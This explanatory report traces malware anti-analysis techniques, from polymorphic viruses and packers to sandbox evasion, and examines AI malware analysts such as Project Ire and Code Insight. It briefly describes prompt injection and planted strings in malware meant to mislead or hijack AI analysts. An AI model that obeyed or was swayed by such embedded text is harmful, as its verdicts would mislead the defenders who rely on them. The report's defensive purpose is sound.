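# What decades of malware anti-analysis techniques predict about attacks on AI analysts

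## What does a malware analyst do, and how much of it does AI now do?

Malware is software written to do harm on other people's computers, for example by stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or giving an intruder a way back in. Malware analysts find out what such a program does so that defenders can block it and recognise related programs. For about forty years, malware authors have resisted this work with anti-analysis techniques, which are anything a program does to stop people or tools from working out what it does. Since 2023 AI systems have taken on a growing share of the reading, and since 2025 some malware has carried text meant to mislead them. How well the history of anti-analysis predicts attacks on AI analysts depends a good deal on what analysts do and which parts of the job AI has taken over.

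### One file, from arrival to report

The stages are easiest to see on a real file. On 28 May 2026, Microsoft researchers searching VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products, picked out a small Windows file that one of 72 products had flagged. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026) describes the file.

An analyst who receives such a file begins with triage, a quick sorting to decide which files need closer attention. The analyst identifies the file type and checks whether anyone has seen the file before. For the second check, analysts usually compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and look for it in lists of known malware. Here the search would have failed. The security company Acronis had published hashes for LOTUSLITE, a family of backdoors (malware that gives an outsider remote control of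 a machine), but any change to a file changes its hash, and this variant was not on the list. With one alarm out of 72 and no match, a busy analyst could reasonably have moved on.

The next step is static analysis, which means studying a program's contents without running it. Programs reach their users as binaries, long runs of machine instructions that people can barely read. A disassembler translates them into a readable list of instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something close to source code. Recovering a program's logic is called reverse engineering, and a single large program can take an analyst hours. The decompiled LOTUSLITE code contained a routine that copied the program into a new folder and set Windows to start it at login. Other routines contacted a remote server, disguised the traffic as Google and Microsoft services, and let whoever ran the server type commands and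 collect files.

Malware authors have two standard ways to prevent this kind of reading. Obfuscation rewrites code so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and restores it only when the program runs, so static analysis reveals little except the packer.

Dynamic analysis avoids some of these problems by running the program under observation. A sandbox, an isolated and monitored system, does this automatically for large numbers of files. A debugger lets an analyst pause a running program and inspect it step by step. Static analysis alone can mislead even when nothing hides the code. Botelho (2026), in *Validating detection rules against live malware with AI*, had the AI model Claude write eight detection rules from static analysis, and four of them failed to fire when the malware ran. After Claude investigated and rewrote them, all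 eight worked. But evasive malware hides its harmful behaviour when it detects signs of analysis. A sandbox may also record very little if it receives the LOTUSLITE file alone, because the file is a library, which does nothing until another program loads it.

Finally, the analyst decides whether the program is malicious or benign and writes a report that sets out the evidence and lists traces others can use to find the same program. Nobody can check the verdict mechanically. Plenty of legitimate software also resists reverse engineering, to protect trade secrets or stop cheating in games, so one suspicious feature is weak evidence by itself, and the analyst has to build a case from several pieces of evidence.

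### The attacker writes the evidence

The person who wrote the malware also wrote most of what the analyst reads. In the LOTUSLITE file, one function's name suggests that it removes a network driver, but it writes the entry that starts the malware at login. Many other functions have names related to banks and QR codes, but most of them only show a message or quit. The malware also shows the victim a message that a PDF is corrupted. The file contains a plain-text string naming the espionage group Mustang Panda as its author. Acronis had linked the family to that group on other grounds, with moderate confidence. The Microsoft researchers left the question of authorship open, since the string could be a developer's leftover, a trophy or a plant.

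Analysts care about provenance, the record of where evidence came from and who could have shaped it. An attacker can easily change a name inside a file, but the instruction that contacts the server is harder to fake because the attack needs it to work. Experienced analysts learn to trust the second kind of evidence more, although malware can also fake its behaviour when it is being watched.

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and explain code. It receives its operator's instructions and the material under study as one stream of text, with no reliable separation between them. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in the material so that the model treats it as an instruction. Text can also do damage without giving an instruction. Microsoft's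 researchers pointed out that the mere presence of the Mustang Panda string could bias a model's verdict.

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next, until it reaches an answer. In this report, an AI analyst is any system built on a large language model that examines suspicious files and explains or judges them, with or without tools.

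### From summaries to agents

The first widely available AI analyst, VirusTotal's Code Insight, launched in April 2023 (VirusTotal, 2023). At launch, it covered only some of the scripts that users uploaded in PowerShell, a command language built into Windows. A Google model summarised each of these scripts in plain English from its contents alone, without antivirus results. VirusTotal expected adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their attack to get past it, and said it was crucial that a human analyst oversee the output.

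Compiled programs are much harder to analyze than scripts, which are already text. In July 2024, *Scaling Up Malware Analysis with Gemini 1.5 Flash* (Quintero, Berry et al.) described a way to handle them in bulk. The researchers unpacked and decompiled 1,000 Windows programs, chosen at random from VirusTotal's incoming files, and gave the decompiled code to the Google model. The model took an average of 12.72 seconds per file, not counting unpacking and decompiling. The slowest file, a large obfuscated backdoor, took just under a minute, while the researchers thought a person might need several hours.

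They also described how this chain of steps can fail. If the unpacking step meets a packer it cannot undo, the decompiler recovers only the packer's own code, and the model can report only that the program is unpacking something. Packing, an old technique, thus defeats the model without being aimed at it. Later that year, Quintero and Ramírez (2024), in *Empowering Gemini for Malware Analysis with Code Interpreter and Google Threat Intelligence*, gave the model a tool for running its own code, partly to deal with obfuscation.

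*Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports a test of the method in which VirusTotal ran Code Insight on all 9,981 new Apple programs it received on 18 October 2025. More than seventy antivirus engines together flagged 67 of them, while Code Insight flagged 164. Manual review found that 30 of the engines' alarms were false positives from Microsoft's product, which Microsoft then corrected. Code Insight also caught a data-stealing Mac program that no engine detected that day, though eleven did ten days later.

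Code Insight's own errors tended to be false alarms. It accurately described one component of a legitimate reverse-engineering tool but did not recognise its purpose and labelled it malware. Many of the other files that only Code Insight flagged were programs such as adware and licence-key generators, which people can reasonably classify as malware or not. The test also doesn't show what share of the day's malware Code Insight caught. Measuring that would require a careful review of the roughly 9,800 files that raised no alarm, and the team reported no such review.

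Analysts who prefer to keep their own tools can now use AI models within them. VirusTotal's *Integrating Code Insight into Reverse Engineering Workflows* (2025) announced a way for analysts to send it disassembled or decompiled code and get back a description. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes an open-source project that links general coding agents to the main reverse-engineering programs. More than 200,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have bookmarked the project. Hex-Rays, which makes the disassembler IDA Pro, now sells an agent that works alongside the analyst and a malware triage add-on. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm Intezer has used AI to rebuild source code for one of the Turla espionage group's backdoors from the compiled program.

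### Project Ire and its two tests

*Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published by Microsoft in August 2025, describes an agent that receives a file with no information about its origin and must decide by itself whether it is malicious. Automated tools first identify the file's type, structure and points of interest. Other tools then map how the program's functions call one another, and the language model examines the important functions one at a time, using decompilers, sandboxes and documentation searches as needed. Each finding goes into a log that Microsoft calls a chain of evidence. Before the final report, a separate validator can check the model's claims against that log and statements from human experts. In one published case, the model claimed that a function was an anti-debugging trick, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported.

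Microsoft tested the system twice and scored it by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious files that the system flags. A cautious system can have high precision but poor recall because it flags few files, nearly all of them malicious.

The first test used Windows drivers, low-level programs that often control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public collection of drivers that attackers use, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of the drivers correctly. It flagged 83% of the malicious drivers (recall) and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones. Of the drivers it flagged, 98% were malicious (precision).

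The second test was much harder. It used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts. All the files dated from after the language models were trained, so they could not have been in the training data. Precision stayed high at 0.89, with 4% of benign files wrongly flagged, but recall fell to 0.26. The table shows both results as small counts, based on roughly the mix of files that the published rates imply.

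| Test | Malicious files | Caught | Missed | Benign files | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 100 | 83 | 17 | 100 | 2 | 83 of 85 | 83 of 100 |
| Hard files | 100 | 26 | 74 | 80 | 3 | 26 of 29 | 26 of 100 |

In the second test, nearly nine out of ten of the files Ire flagged as malicious were malicious, but it missed about three quarters of the malware. The Hacker News (2025) mixed up these two measures when it wrote that Ire had correctly classified nearly nine out of ten malicious files.

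The counts also show that Ire's benign verdicts were unreliable in the second test, which the headline figures hide. Ire left about 151 of the 180 files unflagged, and 74 of those were malicious. A file that it passed as benign was therefore about as likely to be malware as not, which is hardly better than the odds before the analysis. Ire could still identify malware among such files, but its benign verdicts are more interesting to an attacker, who mostly wants to get one.

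Precision also depends on the share of files that are malicious. Slightly more than half of the hard files seem to have been malicious. If only one file in a hundred were malicious and Ire's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 files it would catch 26 of the 100 malicious ones and raise 396 false alarms, and its precision would drop to about 6%. Ordinary files are easier than these, so the real figure would probably be better, but it can't be estimated from the 0.89 measured on the hard files. The second test was also difficult by design. It used only files that the rest of Microsoft's automation had failed to classify, so each malicious file Ire correctly identified would otherwise have waited for an expert.

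The newest published result appears to be Ire's analysis of the LOTUSLITE file. In a single run, using only its decompiler-based tools, Ire judged the file malicious and described its behaviour in enough detail for the researchers to match it to Acronis's account. It noted the misleading driver name and did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic. A week after the researchers found the file, seven of 70 products flagged it. This is a good result, but it covers one file, chosen by the people who built Ire. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, also described several cases in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* in which Ire contradicted a human expert and was right. Neither the LOTUSLITE result nor these cases replace a new measurement of recall.

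The 2025 figures are probably out of date, because the underlying models have improved so much. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested reverse-engineering agents on puzzle programs and found that the choice of base model mattered most, while prompting style had a secondary effect. SRE-Bench is a set of reverse-engineering challenges built from private programs. According to OpenAI figures reported in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.9% of them at the first attempt, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 88.0% at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. A version of Ire built on such a model would probably find well over a quarter of the hard malware, but how much more is a guess, because understanding a program and judging its purpose are different skills.

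Research on that second skill has had mixed results. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) tested seven language models and found that they still had trouble tying their claims to particular code and assembling the steps of an attack. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) reports better results from a specialised agent, which named the attack techniques in malware with about 93% precision and 94% recall. Without the component that searches for further evidence, recall fell to 74%, so the agent's accuracy depends on finding the right code as well as reasoning about it.

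### How much runs without a person

Google has gone furthest in selling this kind of agent. Its product, Agentic, is a conversational assistant inside Google Threat Intelligence, a paid research service for security teams. It entered public preview in October 2025 (Google, *Threat Profiles GA, Agentic Public Preview, Crowdsourced AI and new sandbox capabilities*, 2025) and became generally available to Enterprise and Enterprise Plus customers on 2 February 2026 (Google, *Agentic General Availability (GA), now accessible from Private Scanning reports*, 2026).

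*Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes four cases. In the first, an analyst submits a Linux program that Google has no data on. A scan classifies it as malicious, and the agent then uses the sandbox results to explain its behaviour and recommends what to do. In the other three, the agent could draw on what Google or others already knew about the malware. The vendor chose these examples and gives no error rates. Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra say that some files may still need manual reverse engineering, and they expect sophisticated attackers to find ways to subvert automated reasoning.

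In May 2026 Google gave the agent an isolated workspace that lasts for a whole session. Until then the agent had treated each request more or less separately. Google's *Advanced HTA & Office Document Analysis + Persistent File System in Agentic* (2026) explains that it can now explore a file's contents, extract hidden code and keep evidence throughout a long investigation. It follows a fixed decision tree to classify Office documents as benign, suspicious or malicious. Google was still adding file types in late November. Positive Technologies' *AI platform for Threat Intelligence by Google* (2026) reports that Google advises users to verify the findings, because the platform can make things up and some obfuscation hinders its analysis.

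Code Insight and Agentic are products that security teams now use. Ire's status is less clear. Microsoft called it a prototype in 2025, but it had already written a strong enough case against one piece of espionage malware to justify blocking it automatically, and Microsoft Defender, the company's security product, later blocked it. Microsoft's *Project Ire*, an undated page still online in August 2026, says that Ire "will ship" inside the Defender organisation. The specialised agent for naming attack techniques is a research prototype.

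There seems to be no public figure for the share of malware verdicts that AI reaches without human review. The closest figures cover security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Dropzone AI, which ran the survey, sells AI for such investigations, and most SOC alerts don't involve taking a program apart. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) suggests a larger role for people, but the two findings can both be true because an AI may investigate an alert that a person then has to resolve.

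In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) allows the agent to plan the work, run the tools and interpret the output, but in every arrangement the human verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Zeltser also tells analysts to keep the agent inside the isolated lab, because the sample may contain prompt injection meant to hijack the agent.

That advice suits a person examining one file, but it can't govern triage at VirusTotal's scale. The service receives more than two million files a day, and its team wants Code Insight to reason about every one of them. Before AI, people closely examined fewer than 1% of new files. Most of the rest went only through automatic scanners, and if those found nothing, there was no further analysis. If an attacker fools the AI at this stage, a person may never examine the file, though probably no one would have examined it in 2022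 either.

Human review is also moving later in the process. Google's *Agentic Flows & API, and Threat Actor Naming Updates* (2026) describes a programming interface, available in preview since August 2026, that lets a customer's own systems start a malware analysis and attach the results to an alert before an analyst opens it. The analyst then starts from the AI's account of the file. *VirusTotal Inside the Agent Loop* (Quintero, 2026) describes a further step, in which other companies' AI agents consult Code Insight as they work and its judgements become part of their decisions, "not something a human checks afterwards".

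## How did malware make its code hard to read, and how did analysts respond?

The contest over readable code began with computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs and run when a user opens the infected file. Nachenberg (1997), who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, described the contest's first decade in *Computer Virus–Antivirus Coevolution*. By November 1996 there were more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the operating system that most personal computers ran before Windows. Nachenberg thought antivirus companies were partly responsible for how clever newer viruses had become, because each improvement in their products gave virus writers a reason to look for a new disguise.

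### Signatures, encryption and emulators

Early viruses made exact copies of themselves. An analyst could pick out a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of a virus and in no other program, and add this signature to a scanner's list. The scanner then searched each file for every signature on the list. This was slow on the computers of the time, so antivirus companies looked for shortcuts. Most viruses were under four kilobytes long and sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could find nearly all of them by reading less than eight kilobytes. Later scanners followed a program's first instructions wherever they led and searched only there.

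All of this depended on the virus looking the same in every file, which encryption prevented. Cascade, one of the first encrypted DOS viruses, scrambled most of its code and put a short routine called a decryptor in front to unscramble it when the program ran. Most encrypted viruses changed the key with each infection, so two copies could have almost no bytes in common, just as shifting every letter of a sentence by one place produces different text from shifting it by two.

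They did share the decryptor, which had to stay readable to run. Antivirus companies therefore took their signatures from the decryptor, which worked in most cases but made detection less accurate. Many decryptors offered only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and short signatures are more likely to turn up in an innocent program or a different virus. To check a suspected match, scanners began trying simple decryption methods on the file to see whether a known virus appeared underneath. Nachenberg's colleagues called this x-raying, and it often succeeded because most of the encryption was weak.

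Virus writers then began to vary the decryptor as well, producing what are called polymorphic viruses. "The Variable Virus" (Virus Bulletin, 1990) analyzed the first known example, Mark Washburn's 1260. The virus mixed a changing number of useless instructions into its decryptor, so analysts could no longer extract a simple search string.

Two years later, a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger turned the idea into the Mutation Engine, a component that other people could attach to their own viruses. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* (1992), Dark Avenger uploaded it to several bulletin boards with instructions. Nachenberg estimated that the more complex engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of different decryptors.

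Antivirus companies first responded by writing a separate detection program for each engine. *1992 Michelangelo*, a history of the period, reports that the better laboratories quickly shipped a detector that found between 90% and 99% of infected files, then followed it with one that found them all. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) cites tests by Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some files infected through the Mutation Engine, occasionally as many as 10%. Even a few missed files matter, because if a user replaces only the infected files that the scanner finds, the missed copies keep spreading, and eventually every file on the machine can carry a copy that the scanner does not recognise.

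Each of these detection programs also took a trained analyst a lot of work and slowed the scanner down. They tended to raise false alarms because a decryptor that can take almost any form is hard to tell from ordinary code.

The better answer was to let the virus decrypt itself. Even an elaborate decryptor has to restore the real virus before the virus can do anything, and in the polymorphic viruses of the time this inner part was the same in every infection. In the mid-1990s several companies built emulators into their scanners. An emulator imitates a computer's processor, so a program can run inside it without affecting the real machine. The scanner ran a suspicious program in the emulator and regularly searched the parts of memory that the program had changed. Once the virus had decrypted itself, an ordinary signature was enough to detect it. Writing a polymorphic engine still took weeks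 or months, but Nachenberg wrote that analysts could now add a new polymorphic virus to a scanner within minutes or hours instead of days or months.

Emulation took time on every user's computer. The scanner could stop emulating an infected file as soon as it recognised the virus, but most files are clean, and nothing in a clean file showed when it was safe to stop. Five minutes of emulation per program would have caught almost every polymorphic virus, but no one would have used a scanner that slow. Stopping after a few instructions would have missed viruses that began with useless work. In 1997, antivirus researchers had not agreed on how to decide when to stop.

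An emulator that imitated one processor model might also fail on a virus written for an older one, and running every file on some twenty imitated models would have been far too slow. Nachenberg, whose employer sold this technology, conceded that it could not detect some classes of polymorphic virus, and that these were potentially no harder to write than the others.

### Viruses with no fixed body

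Emulators worked because the virus code, once decrypted, was the same in every copy. Metamorphic viruses have no such constant code, because they rewrite themselves from one generation to the next. Two copies may look different even in memory while doing the same thing.

Early viruses that rearranged their own code were easier to detect than their number of possible versions suggested. Win32/Ghost, discovered in 2000, reordered its ten routines each time it spread, which allowed 3,628,800 versions (10 × 9 × … × 1). Yet Ször and Ferrie report that search strings could still detect it, presumably because only the order of the routines changed. How hard a virus was to find therefore depended less on how many versions it had than on whether they still shared anything recognisable.

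The Russian virus writer Zombie designed Zmist, which appeared in early 2001, to take a Windows program apart, insert itself among the program's own instructions and put everything back together in working order. This left no fixed body to appear during emulation, and no fixed location for scanners to check, a shortcut they had used since the 1980s to save time. Ferrie and Ször, who analysed it for Virus Bulletin (2001), called it one of the most complex viruses ever written. They also found that the disguise made Zmist less reliable. It sometimes never ran because it landed in a random part of the program, and it could not infect files in which it failed to distinguish code from data.

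Defenders had several ways to detect metamorphic viruses, though none was as convenient as a signature. They could disassemble the file, ignore the filler and look for the virus's essential instructions in the right order. They could also use an emulator if an analyst specified where to pause and which values to examine, because even a metamorphic virus has to assemble the correct data before it calls the operating system. Both methods required someone to study each virus closely and write a small detection program for it. Ször and Ferrie warned that customers might wait weeks or months for protection if their scanner could not receive such programs through its regular updates. Most scanners still sometimes missed ACG, an older metamorphic virus for DOS, even though Virus Bulletin regularly included it in its product tests.

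Quicker methods produced more false alarms. Zmist usually left a file with an unusual layout, which a scanner could check for almost instantly, but compressed legitimate programs could have the same layout.

A more general answer came from compilers, which turn source code into programs and routinely delete instructions that have no effect and replace calculations with their results. *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* proposed using the same methods to simplify a virus before emulation or in place of it, and found them powerful against Zmist and Simile, another metamorphic virus of the period. These methods can undo part of the clutter that mutation adds without first identifying the virus. Around the same time, Christodorescu and Jha's *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* described malware detection as a game of obfuscation and deobfuscation.

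Ferrie and Ször ended their account of Zmist by saying that the defenders were "once again one step ahead". Zmist never became a major threat. In Virus Bulletin's (2005) table of reported infections for November 2004, it accounted for 0.30% of incidents, while the email worm Netsky accounted for 51%.

### Packers and automatic unpackers

Worms such as Netsky spread as complete programs instead of hiding inside other programs, which made them much easier to disguise. A polymorphic virus had to carry its mutation engine into every file it infected, where analysts could study it. Someone distributing a complete program can disguise it with a packer beforehand, without including the packing tool.

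Packers began as a way to make programs smaller, and some analysts' tools could recognise specific packers and reverse them. That stopped working when malware authors wrote their own packers. Industry reports from around 2010 estimated that 35% of packed malware used a custom packer. Estimates of how much of all malware was packed were high but unreliable. *WaveAtlas* (2015) describes a 2010 doctoral thesis by Daniel Reynaud in which more than 95% of 100,000 samples were packed, but 56% of the samples belonged to a single malware family because of how Reynaud had collected them.

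Automatic unpackers used the same idea as the emulating scanner. A packed program has to write its real instructions into memory and then run them, and a tool can watch for that sequence without knowing which packer was used. Researchers built several such tools between 2006 and 2008. Renovo followed a program instruction by instruction and saved a copy of memory whenever new code appeared. OmniUnpack watched larger blocks of memory, which was faster but less precise. *Eureka* (Sharif, Yegneswaran and colleagues, 2008) periodically checked the running program for statistical signs that it had finished unpacking, then saved it and passed it to a disassembler.

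Each tool had to detect when the program had finished unpacking, much the same problem Nachenberg had described for emulators. Most relied on simplifying assumptions that the whole program would be in memory at some moment, that the last layer to be unpacked would contain the real program, that the packer would have finished its work by then, and that everything would happen within one process.

In *SoK*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues (2015) tested how often real packers fit these assumptions. They built a system that ran each file in an emulator for up to 30 minutes and recorded all the code the program wrote and then executed. They sorted the packers into six types by how hard it was to recover the original program.

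They used two collections. The first contained 685 files protected with 389 publicly available packers. The second contained 7,729 malware samples submitted to Anubis, a public sandbox, between 2007 and 2014. These samples looked packed but matched no packer known to the standard tools. The researchers took at most one sample per malware family per month, which avoided the problem with Reynaud's collection. During the test, 6,088 of the Anubis samples unpacked themselves.

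| Type | How the program comes back | Available packers | Custom packers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores everything, then the program starts | 173 (25.3%) | 443 (7.3%) |
| II | Several layers unpack one after another | 56 (8.2%) | 752 (12.4%) |
| III | Several layers unpack with jumps back and forth between them | 352 (51.4%) | 3,993 (65.6%) |
| IV | The whole program is in memory at some point, but packer code keeps running alongside it | 86 (12.6%) | 843 (13.8%) |
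| V | Pieces of the program appear only when needed | 6 (0.9%) | 46 (0.8%) |
| VI | Each piece appears when needed and disappears again | 12 (1.8%) | 11 (0.2%) |

The most important assumption behind the unpackers was that the complete program is in memory at some moment. This is true of the first four types, which include 6,031 of the 6,088 custom samples (99%). The unpackers' other assumptions were less reliable. In 14% of the custom samples, the last layer did not contain the original program, so a tool that saved only that layer would have recovered part of the packer instead. Google's researchers had a similar failure in 2024 when they gave decompiled programs to a language model.

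Packers were not evolving, at least by this measure. Type III made up 61% to 71% of the custom samples in every year from 2007 to 2014, and average complexity stayed roughly level, even though stronger packers were on sale throughout. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues pointed out that the strongest types take more work to develop and slow the program down. They also suggested that a Type III packer might already be good enough to get past automated scanners, in which case malware authors had no reason to use a stronger one.

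That explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it directly. The sorting was also less exact than the table suggests, because the system put samples in Type III by default when it could not separate the packer's code from the program's. This may have inflated Type III, the largest group. About a fifth of the samples did not unpack; they may not have been packed, or may have failed to run properly in the emulator. The study also left out code virtualisation, the form of protection that causes analysts the most trouble.

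### Code virtualisation

Code virtualisation, unlike packing, never puts the original instructions back into memory. ANY.RUN, a company that runs a malware sandbox, describes it as turning code into pseudo-instructions that the program interprets as it runs. These are in effect a private language, and the malware's author ships the interpreter with the program. An analyst who saves the contents of memory gets that interpreter and a block of data that no standard disassembler can read. Analysts dealt with polymorphic viruses and packers by waiting for the program to restore itself, but that doesn't work against virtualisation.

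Analysts can reverse engineer the interpreter, work out what each pseudo-instruction means and translate the program back. This can work, but it takes a specialist a long time, and the next program may use a different private language. Analysts can also record everything the processor executes and keep only the instructions that affect the program's interactions with the operating system. This avoids decoding the language but covers only what the program did during that run. In 2015 Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues still called virtualisation an unsolved problem.

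Virtualisation was nevertheless uncommon in the malware the researchers counted. Among Anubis samples that one detection tool recognised as packed, the share using Themida, a well-known product with virtualisation, fell from 6% in 2007 to under 1% in 2013. The share using UPX, a simple Type I packer, rose from 30% to 55%. The tool's list of packers may have been out of date, and the tool would not have detected custom virtualisation. Still, the researchers thought malware writers might choose a simple packer like UPX because it is common and so does not make a program look suspicious.

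Companies also pack their own software. Armadillo, one of the few packers in the study to reach Type VI, is a commercial product for protecting legitimate programs. One sample packed with it ran two cooperating processes, each with about a hundred layers of code. Even heavy protection therefore didn't prove that a program was malicious, so defenders had to find out what was inside.

### What mathematics rules out

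Theorists have asked whether either side could win outright. Their best-known results are negative, and people often overstate them.

Fred Cohen, who carried out some of the first academic research on computer viruses, gave the earliest of these arguments. In Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, it takes only a few lines, and it runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that examines any program and always correctly answers whether it is a virus, meaning whether it infects other programs.
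2. Someone could then write a program, P, that contains D and uses it to examine P itself.
3. P does the opposite of whatever D predicts. If D's answer is "virus", P infects nothing. If D's answer is "not a virus", P infects other programs.
4. D is wrong about P in both cases, so a detector that is always right cannot exist.

Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. The argument closely follows Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will ever finish, and Nachenberg cited Turing when explaining why emulators could not determine when to stop. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other parts of an analyst's job, such as determining whether a program will unpack itself or whether it contains behaviour that waits for a trigger.

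Cohen's proof shows that each detector is wrong about at least one program. It does not show that such programs are common, or that a detector must be wrong about any virus people actually encounter. It also does not rule out a detector that avoids missing viruses by accepting false alarms. A scanner that flagged every program would never miss a virus but would be useless, while a more sensible one could flag the few programs it cannot decide about and pass them to a person. In 2000, the IBM researchers Dave Chess and Steve White presented a stronger result, that no detector can be error-free for some self-changing viruses, but this does not rule out detectors that make occasional errors. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise argues that the impossibility of perfect detection does not make detection hopeless.

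The second result limits what people can hide. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no tool can make every program perfectly unreadable. Their standard was a "virtual black box", meaning that people can learn nothing from the obfuscated code that they couldn't learn by giving the program inputs and looking at its outputs.

The proof uses programs that reveal more to someone who has the code than to someone who can only run them. One such program has two functions. The first returns a secret if it receives one very long password, and otherwise returns nothing. The second accepts any program as input and tests whether that program returns the secret when given the password. Someone who can only type in inputs will almost certainly never guess the password, and so can't tell this program from one with no secret. But anyone who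 has the code can feed the program to its own second function and get a yes. This works however thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because scrambling must not change what the program does.

Some obfuscation may still work, because the programs in the proof are artificial and a tool might hide a great deal about more ordinary ones. Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker standard, under which nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that do the same thing, and cryptographers have since proposed ways to meet it. But even perfect black-box obfuscation would not hide malware's behavior, because anyone can still run the program and observe what it does, such as which files it encrypts and which servers it contacts.

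The third result is closer to daily practice. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed that an attacker can hide values in a program so that working them out exactly, without running it, is an NP-hard problem, for which no fast general solution is known. They used this method to disguise three well-known worms that four commercial scanners had all recognised. Two of the scanners then missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. An experimental detector that searched for a suspicious sequence of actions, instead of the fixed bytes ordinary scanners search for, also missed all three.

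The experiment showed how fragile the tools of 2007 were. A simpler version of the method, without the theorem's mathematical guarantee, defeated the detectors, and the experimental detector failed partly because its disassembler lost track of the program. The NP-hardness argument showed that better static tools would eventually meet a limit as well. That limit applies to the general problem, though, and many individual cases of an NP-hard problem are easy to solve.

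The method made programs more than three times as large on average and slowed demanding ones by about half. Moser and colleagues doubted that this would deter a malware author, though they had not seen such techniques in real malware. They concluded that analysts should rely more on dynamic analysis, because most obfuscation loses its effect once the code runs. They thought this more promising than the simpler option of flagging heavily obfuscated programs as malicious, which could raise false alarms.

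### Raising the price of reading

Obfuscation seldom made malware impossible to understand, but it changed how much work defence took and who bore the burden. Analysts eventually read Cascade, Zmist and the viruses built with the Mutation Engine, and a specialist with enough time can read virtualised code. Emulation made each new polymorphic virus easy for analysts to handle, but it took years to arrive and slowed scans for every user. Packers returned the advantage to malware authors, who could disguise a new release with little effort while defenders had to unpack each file before they could judge it.

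Moderate protection was enough for most malware authors, which would explain why packers stayed so similar for eight years. People closely examined only a small fraction of new files, so malware could succeed if reading it took more effort than anyone was willing to put into that file. From the first emulators to the automatic unpackers, the defenders' easiest general response was to run the program and let it decode itself. This depended on the program behaving the same way under observation as it did on a victim's computer.

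## How did malware learn to behave well while being watched?

Malware authors found two ways to make a program behave differently in a laboratory than on a victim's computer. Some malware looks for signs of an analyst and, if it finds them, quits, crashes or behaves like an ordinary application. Other malware skips this check and waits for a date, a command or a particular victim, so an analyst who runs it for a few minutes on a blank machine sees nothing suspicious.

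In *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018), Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues distinguished evasion techniques that look for a sandbox from those that work whether or not one is present. They argued that malware writers were turning to the second kind because sandbox makers had worked mainly on making sandboxes harder to detect. For example, malware can wait before doing anything harmful, and hiding the sandbox better does not prevent this.

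### Noticing a debugger

Programmers created debuggers to find mistakes in their own software, so they didn't design the early ones to be hidden from the program being examined. To pause a program, a debugger may have to alter the program's code or use a special feature of the processor, and the operating system may record that a debugger is present. A program can check for these traces. It can also time itself, because it runs far more slowly when a person steps through its instructions one by one.

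Analysts responded by hiding the traces. A tool can erase the operating system's record, or intercept the program's query and return the result an ordinary computer would give. Afianian and colleagues found that most of the simple checks were as easy to defeat as to write. An analyst can also find a check in the code, change its result and carry on, but this takes skill and time, and a sandbox processing thousands of files has nobody to do it.

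Faking the answers works only for checks that defenders already know. *Analysis, Anti-Analysis, Anti-Anti-Analysis* (Botacin, da Rocha and colleagues, 2017) describes this as an arms race, because new tricks keep appearing and the tools need constant updates. When Botacin and colleagues unpacked about 6,000 samples, they found most of the anti-analysis tricks in the packers and far fewer in the malware underneath, so many malware authors didn't have to write the tricks themselves.

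### Why a virtual machine cannot disappear

A sandbox has to return to a clean state after every file. The easiest way to do that is with a virtual machine, a computer that software imitates inside a real one, because the operator can save its state once and restore it after each run. Most automated analysis therefore happened in virtual machines or emulators, and malware authors began to treat signs of either as evidence of an analyst.

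Some of these signs belong to a particular product, such as the names of its monitoring tools, and operators can change them. Others come from the virtual machine itself. *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007), by Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues from three universities and two virtual machine software companies, concluded that nobody could remove all of those.

A hostile program can detect a virtual machine even if ordinary software runs perfectly well in it. The virtual machine only has to imitate the features that ordinary software relies on. Making it indistinguishable from a real machine would take more than a little extra engineering, because it would have to imitate everything that any program could measure.

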